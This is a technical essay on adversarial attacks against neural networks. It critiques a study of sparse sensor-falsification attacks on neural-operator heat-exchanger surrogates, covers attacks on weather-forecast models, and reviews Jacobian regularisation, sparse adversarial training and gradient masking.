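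The figures may be root-mean-square changes per output instead of lengths, in which case the true lengths would be √15,908, or about 126, times larger. In an average case, an inlet value can move by up to about 1.9 standard deviations, which would change the outputs by about 0.06 each. That would be a 25% error if the scaled outputs are typically around 0.23, which is plausible. This is a guess, and Roy and colleagues would need to publish the norms together with the output lengths to settle it.

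The meaning of "30% error" is also uncertain. The pressures in the data range from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, so no two differ by more than about 4%. Yet successful attacks changed the predicted pressure by 51% to 73% on average. These percentages almost certainly refer to the scaled pressure, which is zero in the middle of the range. A change of 70% on that scale might be less than 1% of the actual pressure.

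Roy and colleagues computed the clean errors of about 1.5% on unscaled predictions, so comparing them with the errors of more than 30% under attack may mix two scales. On the scaled outputs, the networks' mean squared validation error was 0.012 to 0.014, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.11 or more. This is a relative error of at least 11% for any field with values between −1 and 1. On this scale, the attacks would still increase the error considerably, but by less than the factors of 25 to 42 that Roy and colleagues report.

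### Moves outside the training data

In the theorems, each input can change by at most one standard deviation, while the search limits only the input's new value. This difference is largest for the inputs that matter most in S-DeepONet.

In every simulation, the heat flux follows a sine curve along the wall, zero at both ends and highest in the middle. Only its peak varies, from 8,000 to 20,000 watts per square metre. Roy and colleagues standardize all 100 values with one mean (12,588) and one standard deviation (6,303). A flux of zero is then two standard deviations below the mean, so the search must move a value at the end of the wall by one to three standard deviations. The first-order bound for these inputs should use a budget up to three times as large as the theorems assume.

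The replacement values are also unlike anything in the training data. If the 100 positions are evenly spaced, the third-last position always has about 6% of the peak flux, or at most 1,270. The lowest replacement value is 6,285. A sine curve that reached that value there would peak at about 99,000, five times the highest peak in the data.

Roy and colleagues state that all the altered inputs lie within the convex hull of the training data, meaning that each is a weighted average of training inputs. This is true when the inlet velocity or temperature is changed, but not when a single heat flux value is. Any weighted average of these sine curves is another sine curve of the same shape, so changing one value takes the curve outside the hull. They make the same mistake when they argue that the attacks would escape detection, because they check each reading against its own range and treat the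 readings as independent. Fitting a sine curve to the 100 values would immediately expose every such change. Detection would be harder in a real plant, where profiles are noisier, but neighbouring readings would still be strongly correlated.

The sine curves may also explain why S-DeepONet is so sensitive at the end of the wall. The last three flux values hardly vary in training, so the data contain almost no information about how the output should respond to them. The recurrent encoder processes them last, when they can most influence its final state.

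### A different flow or a wrong prediction?

If someone falsifies a sensor reading, the real flow doesn't change, so the distance from the clean prediction is a reasonable measure of harm. But that distance is a poor way to judge whether the network is flawed, because an exact simulation given the same false reading would also produce a wrong prediction.

*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* distinguishes between comparing the network's new prediction with its old one and comparing it with the solver's answer for the altered input. A perfect network has no error in the second comparison but may show a large difference in the first.

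Most of the successful single-input attacks probably changed the prediction in the way the true flow would change. An altered inlet velocity, with everything else left alone, is just another operating condition of the kind the networks trained on, and we would expect them to be about as accurate there as on the test cases. Three other results fit this explanation:

- When the attack changed one inlet value, the average error among successful attacks was similar for all four networks, between 25% and 29%.
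- Every successful single-input attack produced an output within the normal range of test outputs. At k = 3, between 0% and 28% did.
- Single-input attacks found on MIMONet worked as often on NOMAD as on MIMONet itself (12.5%), and twice as often on the other two networks. Those found on NOMAD also worked at least as often elsewhere.

Roy and colleagues describe transfer between networks as low and suggest combining different networks as a defence. But for these two networks, attacks rarely succeed even when rerun on the network they came from. Judging by the percentages, the samples were also probably only about 8 and 11 attacks. S-DeepONet is the clear exception, since attacks made on it succeeded 83% of the time when rerun on it and at most 6.4% of the time on other networks.

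The three-input attacks on S-DeepONet are much more likely to expose real errors. Raising the last three flux values to the search's maximum adds about 6% to the total heating in an average case. POD-DeepONet's predictions hardly depend on the heat flux, yet its test error of 1.52% is only slightly higher than the other networks'. So heating seems to have little effect on pressure and velocity in the simulated flows, even when its peak varies by a factor of 2.5. A predicted change of more than 40% from 6% more heating is hard to explain physically. Only new simulations with the altered flux profiles could confirm that the errors are real, and Roy and colleagues did not run any.

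Measuring the change in prediction can also lead a search to the wrong inputs. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* compares attacks that maximise this change with attacks that maximise the gap between the prediction and the solver's output, and scores both by that gap. On Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of fluid flow, an eightfold increase in the budget raised the error found by the solver-based attack from 0.13 to 0.73, while the error found by the prediction-based attack stayed at about 0.10. In a sparse setting, where the attack could flip up to 875 cells in a map of porous ground, the solver-based attack found an error of 0.077 and the prediction-based attack 0.029. Roy and colleagues' search may therefore count real changes in the flow as errors and miss the inputs where the networks are most wrong.

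### An accurate linear model and a weak gradient attack

If the linear model is as good as the reported linearisation error of below 8% suggests, an attack that follows the gradient should do nearly as well as the evolutionary search. Roy and colleagues compared the search with projected gradient descent:

| Network | Gradient attack, k = 1 | Search, k = 1 | Gradient attack, k = 3 | Search, k = 3 | Gradient attack, k = 10 | Search, k = 10 |
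|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 6% | 34% | 0% | 34% | 6% | 34% |
| S-DeepONet | 8% | 26% | 6% | 94% | 44% | 100% |
| MIMONet | 0% | 12% | 10% | 16% | 36% | 36% |
| NOMAD | 16% | 12% | 30% | 22% | 82% | 66% |

Only NOMAD gives roughly the result that an accurate linear model would predict. The gradient attack beats the search on NOMAD at k = 10, so the search doesn't always find the worst case.

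Larger moves can explain some of the discrepancy. For a smooth network, the remainder grows as the square of the move while the predicted change grows linearly, so a remainder that is 8% of the predicted change at one standard deviation is about 24% at three. But that is too small to turn a 94% success rate into 6%, especially since the column norms of S-DeepONet identify the right inputs so well.

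The POD-DeepONet results suggest that the gradient attack itself was weak. Only the two inlet values matter in this network, so an adversary could try every combination of their minimum and maximum values in four runs. The problem is therefore very easy, yet the gradient attack succeeded in only 0% to 6% of cases. Roy and colleagues attribute this to poor gradients in the network. They also mention dropout, which randomly switches off units, as a possible cause of vanishing gradients during an attack.

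The step size may also affect the result. The attack took 100 steps of size 0.01. If each step moves an input by 0.01 standard deviations, the attack can travel at most one standard deviation from its starting point, while the search can move an input by up to three. The attack's random restarts may have helped, but the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of gradient quality.

So the 8% figure is compatible with the weak gradient attack, but it doesn't establish that the linear model holds for the successful attacks. A direct test would compare Jδ with the true output change for each attack the search found. That would take one forward-mode pass and two ordinary runs per attack.

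### Does accuracy imply vulnerability?

Roy and colleagues also prove a theorem that they call an impossibility result. Let g be the true system and f a network whose output is within η of g's near some input. Suppose also that their Jacobians differ by at most Lη, for some constant L. Then some change to a single input, of size at most ε, satisfies

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≥ ε s₁ − εLη − (a term of order ε²)

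where s₁ is the largest column norm of the true system's Jacobian. The proof moves the most sensitive input by ε. As the network becomes more accurate, η shrinks and the guaranteed change approaches ε s₁, apart from the last term, which depends on curvature and doesn't shrink with η. Roy and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is an intrinsic consequence of accuracy.

The theorem is correct for changes in the output, but there is a simpler version that doesn't involve derivatives. If the network is within η of the true system at both the original and the altered input, the triangle inequality gives

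‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≥ ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ − 2η

If a faster inlet flow changes the true output by 30%, a network that is accurate to within 1.5% at both speeds must change its prediction by at least 27%. We want this response, because a network without it would be wrong whenever the speed really changed. The theorem shows that an accurate network reproduces the sensitivity of the system it models, not that it makes large errors.

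Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to training in *StablePDENet*. They argue against penalising every change in a network's prediction when the physical system is itself sensitive, and try to match the network's sensitivity to that of the true solution.

The assumption about Jacobians is much stronger than assuming accurate outputs. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) to a function changes its values by at most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 10. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that close values don't imply close derivatives, and justify the assumption by appealing to approximation theory for networks with smooth activations. That theory shows that a network with accurate derivatives exists, but training on output values alone may not find it.

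Their own networks show that it often doesn't. If all four Jacobians were close to the true one, they would also be close to one another, but d_eff ranges from 1.02 to 31.9, and the heat-flux columns are practically zero in one network and among the longest in another. The training data allow this because only three quantities vary between simulations: the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the peak heat flux. Even perfect predictions across all such simulations would determine only three combinations of the 102 columns. How the sensitivity is divided among the 100 heat-flux values depends on the architecture and the training process.

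The theorem therefore covers the less worrying kind of attack, in which the network responds as the true system would. It gives no reason to expect the S-DeepONet failures, in which the network's response is probably much larger than the true system's.

Roy and colleagues infer from the theorem that the only defences are smaller input changes, restricted outputs, more evenly spread sensitivity or lower accuracy. If we measure error against the solver, greater accuracy at the altered inputs is also a defence. Three of the same researchers, Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), tried this a month later in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*. They trained a network on Burgers' equation and compared its predictions with the solver's answers for the altered inputs. An ordinary network had an error of 3.27% on clean inputs and 12.15% under attack. The attack used a smooth bump covering about 20 of the 64 inputs,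 so it was not very sparse.

They then searched for weak points, added solver results for those inputs to the training data and put a filter in front of the network. The error under attack fell to 0.83% and the clean error to 1.21%. Accuracy and robustness both improved, contrary to the supposed trade-off between them. But these were single runs, and the final test used the same kind of attack as the training. The error under attack is also lower than the clean error, which is strange because the search could have chosen a bump of height zero. A search that maximised this error could therefore not reduce it on any input. Either the two figures come from different inputs or the search was maximising something else.

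That paper also summarises the heat-exchanger study inaccurately. It gives success rates above 98% across all four architectures, but the lowest published rate at the 30% threshold is 8.6%.

### Attacks on weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the other physical application where researchers have recently attacked neural networks. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that predicts global weather from the two most recent states of the atmosphere. They made it forecast extreme events that were not coming and miss real ones. In one example, the altered forecast had Hurricane Katrina missing New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions for the defender, detection rates stayed below 3.1%.

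They compare the changes to tampering with less than 0.1% of the measurements, which is less than one polar-orbiting satellite supplies. However, the formal limit is on the average and spread of the changes to each weather variable, not on the number of altered values. The attack therefore need not be sparse, and the top-k bounds don't apply because many tiny changes can add up.

Other attacks on forecasts also aim for a particular false prediction. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) minimises the distance between the model's forecast and a chosen target, and *FABLE* (2025) tries to change the forecast at selected places and leave it nearly unchanged elsewhere. Column norms are a poor guide to such attacks because they measure how far the whole output moves, regardless of direction. An adversary who wants to change the temperature in one city should instead rank the inputs by the gradient of that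 temperature.

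## Training networks to have smaller or steadier Jacobians

The bounds suggest two ways to make a network more robust through training. We can shorten the Jacobian's columns at the training inputs, which lowers the linearised error. We can also keep the Jacobian from changing much near those inputs, which makes the linearised error a better approximation of the true error. Researchers developed most of these methods for small changes to every coordinate of an input, and the methods help much less against large changes to a few coordinates.

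### Penalising the Jacobian

*Jacobian regularisation* adds a penalty on the size of J to the training loss. Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, which is also the root-sum-square of all the column norms:

‖J‖_F = √(s₁² + … + s_d²)

Computing every entry of the Jacobian takes little compute for a ten-class classifier, but networks with many outputs need an estimate. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) estimates ‖J‖_F² by ‖Jz‖², where z is a vector of independent standard normal values. The average of ‖Jz‖² over z is exactly ‖J‖_F², and one forward-mode pass computes Jz, however many outputs there are. With random signs in place of normal values, this is the coin-tossing average from the root-sum-square proof.

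The penalty is meant to push the decision boundary away. Recall that Jakubovitz and Giryes estimate its distance as the score gap divided by ‖g_a − g_b‖, where g_a and g_b are the gradients of the two scores. Since ‖g_a − g_b‖² is at most 2(‖g_a‖² + ‖g_b‖²), and both gradients are rows of J,

distance ≥ (smallest score gap) / (√2 ‖J‖_F)

A smaller J helps only if the gap doesn't shrink in proportion. Dividing every score by ten makes both J and the gap ten times smaller but doesn't move the boundary. This may partly explain why the penalty cut the average norm of J 4.4-fold on handwritten digits, while the distance DeepFool had to move an image rose only 1.7-fold.

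On CIFAR-10, the average distance rose from 1.21% to 3.42% of the image's length, and accuracy stayed at about 89%. A penalty four times as strong raised the distance to 4.83% but lowered accuracy to 86.3%.

These distances give a minimum number of coordinates that an adversary must alter. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, a change to k coordinates has a Euclidean length of at most √k ε, so reaching the boundary takes at least (distance/ε)² coordinates. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. If Jakubovitz and Giryes used that scale and DeepFool found the nearest boundary, the distance rose from about 0.36 to 1.03. At ε = 0.1, an adversary would then need at least 106 coordinates instead of 14. If each coordinate can change by its full range, the minimum rises only from one to two.

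Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried the saliency-map attack, which changes one pixel at a time. Their penalty gave the best protection on CIFAR-10, but on digits it did worse than a penalty on the gradient of the loss. Their explanation is that changing n pixels by A each gives a perturbation of Euclidean length √n |A|, which can be large even when n is small, so their defence is weakest against large changes to few pixels. All three of their attacks follow gradients, so a network could resist them because its gradients have become uninformative rather than because it is robust.

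### An approximate bound on the adversarial loss

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, connect the penalty to adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked inputs. They start by replacing the loss at the attacked input with its first-order approximation:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + u·Jδ

Here u is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. For the usual cross-entropy loss, its length is at most √2. If δ has Euclidean length at most ε, the last term is at most √2 ε‖J‖_F. Wu and Li replace this with a bound in ‖J‖_F² plus a constant, which is easier to train on. When every input can change by up to ε, their bound is ε times the sum of the absolute values of J's entries.

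The only approximation is the first step, which drops the remainder, and the later steps are true inequalities. But Wu and Li multiply the penalty by an adjustable weight, because the full bound may regularise too strongly. With a weight below 1, the penalised loss may not be an upper bound even under the linear model. They also prove a limit on how much worse the penalised loss can be on new data than on the training data. That theorem doesn't cover the true adversarial loss, because the penalised loss still omits the remainder.

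The same argument works for sparse changes. Since ‖Jδ‖ is at most ε(s₁ + … + s_k), the first-order rise in the loss is at most √2 ε(s₁ + … + s_k). This suggests penalising only the k longest columns of J.

### Which columns the penalty shortens

A Frobenius penalty can fall substantially without affecting a sparse adversary. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier's Jacobian has three columns of length 1 and 3,069 of length 0.1. Halving the short columns lowers the Frobenius norm from 5.8 to 3.3, but the sum of the three largest column lengths stays at 3. The penalty acts most strongly on the long columns because its derivative is proportional to length, but they stay long if fitting the data requires it.

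A spectral penalty, which penalizes the largest singular value, can fail to shorten the longest column. In the earlier example with 100 parallel columns of length 0.2 and one orthogonal column of length 1.5, the largest singular value is 2 and comes from the parallel columns. The penalty's gradient with respect to the long column is zero until the parallel columns have each shrunk to length 0.15. After that, reducing the largest singular value further requires shortening the long column too, because no column can be longer than the largest singular value.

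A penalty on the top-k sum would apply equal pressure to shorten each of the k longest columns and none to the rest. As those columns shrank, others would join the top k. The network could still spread its sensitivity over many inputs, which would protect it against changes to three inputs but perhaps expose it to small changes across all of them.

Penalising concentration alone would be a mistake. If one of 102 inputs has a column norm of 1 and the others have norms of 0.01, d_eff is 4. Raising every norm to 1 makes them equal and increases d_eff to its maximum of 102, but it also raises the top-3 sum from 1.02 to 3. Evening out the norms helps only if something else, such as a Frobenius penalty, limits their overall size.

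Jakubovitz and Giryes suggest weighting the rows of J differently, but they did not test a penalty aimed at the longest columns. *Adversarial LassoNet* is closer to such a penalty because it trains a network to ignore most inputs, which makes the columns for those inputs zero everywhere. But Huang and colleagues train the network with small changes to all the inputs and test it on shifted data, so their results don't show how well it resists sparse attacks.

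### Adversarial training as a norm penalty

Adversarial training can also shrink the Jacobian without an explicit penalty. If the attack maximises the change in the class scores, and every permitted input lies in one linear region of a ReLU network, then the attack maximises ‖Jδ‖ and training against it penalises an operator norm of J. Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training and this penalty are equivalent in the limit of very large attack steps. Each step of the attack multiplies by J and then by its transpose, like the power method for finding the largest singular value. One step is rarely enough to find it, which they offer as a reason why training against one-step attacks protects poorly against attacks with more steps.

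The theorem also covers ℓ1 budgets, for which training penalises the Jacobian's largest column norm, s₁. By the same reasoning, training against k-sparse changes inside one linear region would penalise the largest linearised error those changes can cause, including cross-terms.

On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues compared adversarial training with a direct penalty on the largest singular value of J at the training images. They tuned the methods to equal clean accuracy, and the two gave about the same robustness to dense attacks. A penalty on the singular values of each layer's weights, which doesn't depend on the images, barely changed J at the test images.

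The penalty also kept networks close to their linear approximation within the training radius, as adversarial training did. When images were moved in random and adversarial directions, the largest singular value of the Jacobian of the last hidden layer's features stayed low with both methods but rose in an ordinary network. Fewer ReLU units switched on or off near test images, but not near random inputs. A low largest singular value throughout a region would limit every column of the Jacobian there, which is what the regional guarantee needs. However, these measurements only sample the region, and a full-range change to one pixel can go far outside it.

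### Training against sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, tested how well networks trained in different ways resist sparse changes, and developed the attack sPGD partly for use in training. The attack stores the changes to all pixels separately from a mask, which selects the k pixels with the highest scores. These scores are continuous, and the attack updates them using the gradient. One version updates the changes only for the selected pixels, while the other updates them for all pixels so that a newly selected pixel already has a useful value. If the mask stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new scores at random.

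During training, the attack runs for 20 steps per batch and waits ten steps before drawing new scores. It can also change more pixels than in the test. sAT trains only on attacked images. sTRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty for any difference between the predictions on clean and attacked images.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that networks still classify correctly when an adversary can set 20 pixels to any value. The combined attack uses both versions of sPGD and the random search Sparse-RS.

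| Training | No attack | Stronger version of sPGD | Sparse-RS | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ attacks, four networks | 84.6–92.4 | 9.0–9.9 | 6.1–8.5 | 5.3–6.7 |
| ℓ2 attacks, four networks | 89.8–95.2 | 5.8–15.8 | 10.5–18.8 | 4.9–14.1 |
| ℓ1 attacks, two networks | 76.2–80.7 | 17.9–18.1 | 24.6–25.0 | 16.8–16.9 |
| An earlier sparse attack, two networks | 77.5–90.0 | 9.9–27.3 | 2.9–4.9 | 2.4–4.5 |
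| sAT | 84.5 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 89.8 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Training against small changes to every pixel gives very little protection against sparse attacks, and the linear model only partly explains why. In that model, an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers the margin by about as much as an attack that changes twenty colour pixels by 0.5 per coordinate. The ℓ∞ attack makes a total change of 96 over 3,072 inputs, while the sparse attack makes a total change of 30 over 60 coordinates. The sparse attack makes up the difference by picking the coordinates with the largest gradient entries, which are about 3.4 times the average size if the entries are normally distributed.

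In practice the sparse attack is much more damaging. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that a standard ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 classified 48.3% of images correctly under a strong dense attack at 8/255, compared with 5–7% under the sparse attack in the table. The networks differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. A sparse adversary would benefit from the few large gradient entries that ℓ∞ training can leave, and from choosing pixels whose values can change more within the valid range.

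Training against sPGD clearly makes networks more robust, even to the random search. But on these networks, sPGD again breaks far fewer images than the random search does. This gap and the reversed gradient rankings on sparsely trained networks suggest that the networks learn, in part, to mislead sPGD.

### Small gradients without robustness

This problem is called *gradient masking*. Suppose a margin depends on one input x, between 0 and 1, as

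m(x) = 1.5 − 2x + 0.02 sin(100x)

At x = 0, the two slopes cancel exactly, so a Jacobian penalty has nothing to reduce. If we raise the coefficient of the sine to 0.03, the slope becomes +1, which implies to first order that raising x would help the classifier. But raising x to 1 lowers the margin from 1.5 to about −0.5. Training that uses only the gradient at x = 0 can therefore reward a tiny ripple in the function without fixing this weakness.

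In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) produced an extreme case of false robustness by cutting sAT's attack from 20 steps to one. The resulting network correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, but 0.0% under the combined attack. It had apparently learned to use the attack's changes as a clue to the correct class.

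With dense attacks, this kind of collapse usually happens because the changes are the wrong size, and a smaller step in the same direction can fool the network. Zhong and colleagues tried scaling down the sparse changes, but accuracy never fell below 69.1%. Because the strong attacks changed very different pixels, Zhong and colleagues concluded that the one-step attack was changing the wrong pixels. Adjusting the step size or aligning gradients was therefore not enough to fix the problem.

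Sparse training is also less stable because a small change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels. Their theory links the resulting jump in the training gradient to the distance between the old and new perturbations. For the CIFAR-10 budgets they list, that distance can reach 26.8 for sparse changes to 120 pixels (their training budget), compared with 6.9 for ℓ1, 3.5 for ℓ∞ and 1.0 for ℓ2.

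Their remedy is to make the loss a smoother function of the weights. They replace all-or-nothing labels with soft ones based partly on the network's earlier predictions, train on clean as well as attacked images, and add random noise. Soft labels matter most. Used alone, they raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 29.3%, while mixing in the clean loss alone raised it to only 2.6%. The next table compares their combined one-step method with 20-step training.

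| Training | Time | No attack | Stronger version of sPGD | Sparse-RS | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| The same with soft labels and noise | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| One-step method | 50 min | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

The gap between sPGD and the random search shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 6, then to 2. Robustness to the combined attack doesn't fall, so the smoother training probably removes some of the masking without reducing real robustness. It also lowers clean accuracy by about seven points.

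### Training for steadier gradients

Another approach is to penalise changes in the gradient directly. GradAlign, as You and Lee describe it, compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point and penalises a large angle between them. It would penalise the ripple in our example, where the slope is +1 at x = 0 but turns negative once x passes 0.0084. ELLE penalises departures from local linearity and needs less computation. In You and Lee's tests on CIFAR-10, training with GradAlign took 3.0 hours and gave 45.8% accuracy under the strong dense attack, while training with a version of ELLE took 1.0 hour and gave 43.5%.

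A steady gradient in a small region is weak evidence of how a network will respond to a full pixel change. A network can be safe against perturbations of up to 8/255, with a perfectly steady gradient in that range, and still have a margin that falls steeply under larger perturbations.

You and Lee instead train on an upper bound that uses the network's actual outputs. Let Δ be the true change in the class scores, f(x + δ) − f(x), and let u again be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores. The second derivatives of this loss with respect to the scores have a norm of at most ½, so

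loss(x + δ) ≤ loss(x) + u·Δ + ¼‖Δ‖²

For example, suppose a change moves the scores of two classes from (2, 0) to (0, 1), and the first class is correct. The loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31, below the bound of 1.73. The bound has no remainder term because Δ is the actual output change rather than the linear approximation Jδ. The last term penalises that change even where the input gradient does not indicate it. But the bound holds only for the δ that the attack supplies, so a low value doesn't rule out another δ that raises the loss more.

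Using the bound throughout training raised accuracy under the strong dense attack from 45.8% to 47.3% with GradAlign, from 43.5% to 45.5% with ELLE, and from 48.3% to 49.9% with a ten-step attack. Clean accuracy fell by one to five points. The loss also curved less on average around the test images, which should make the first-order remainder smaller.

With one fast method, FGSM-RS, the bound lowered accuracy under attack from 43.3% to 38.5%. You and Lee attribute this to poor attacks during training, which lead the bound to smooth the loss in the wrong places. Their main experiments use only ℓ∞ attacks. Sparse training would probably be more prone to this failure, because one-step sparse attacks often pick the wrong pixels.
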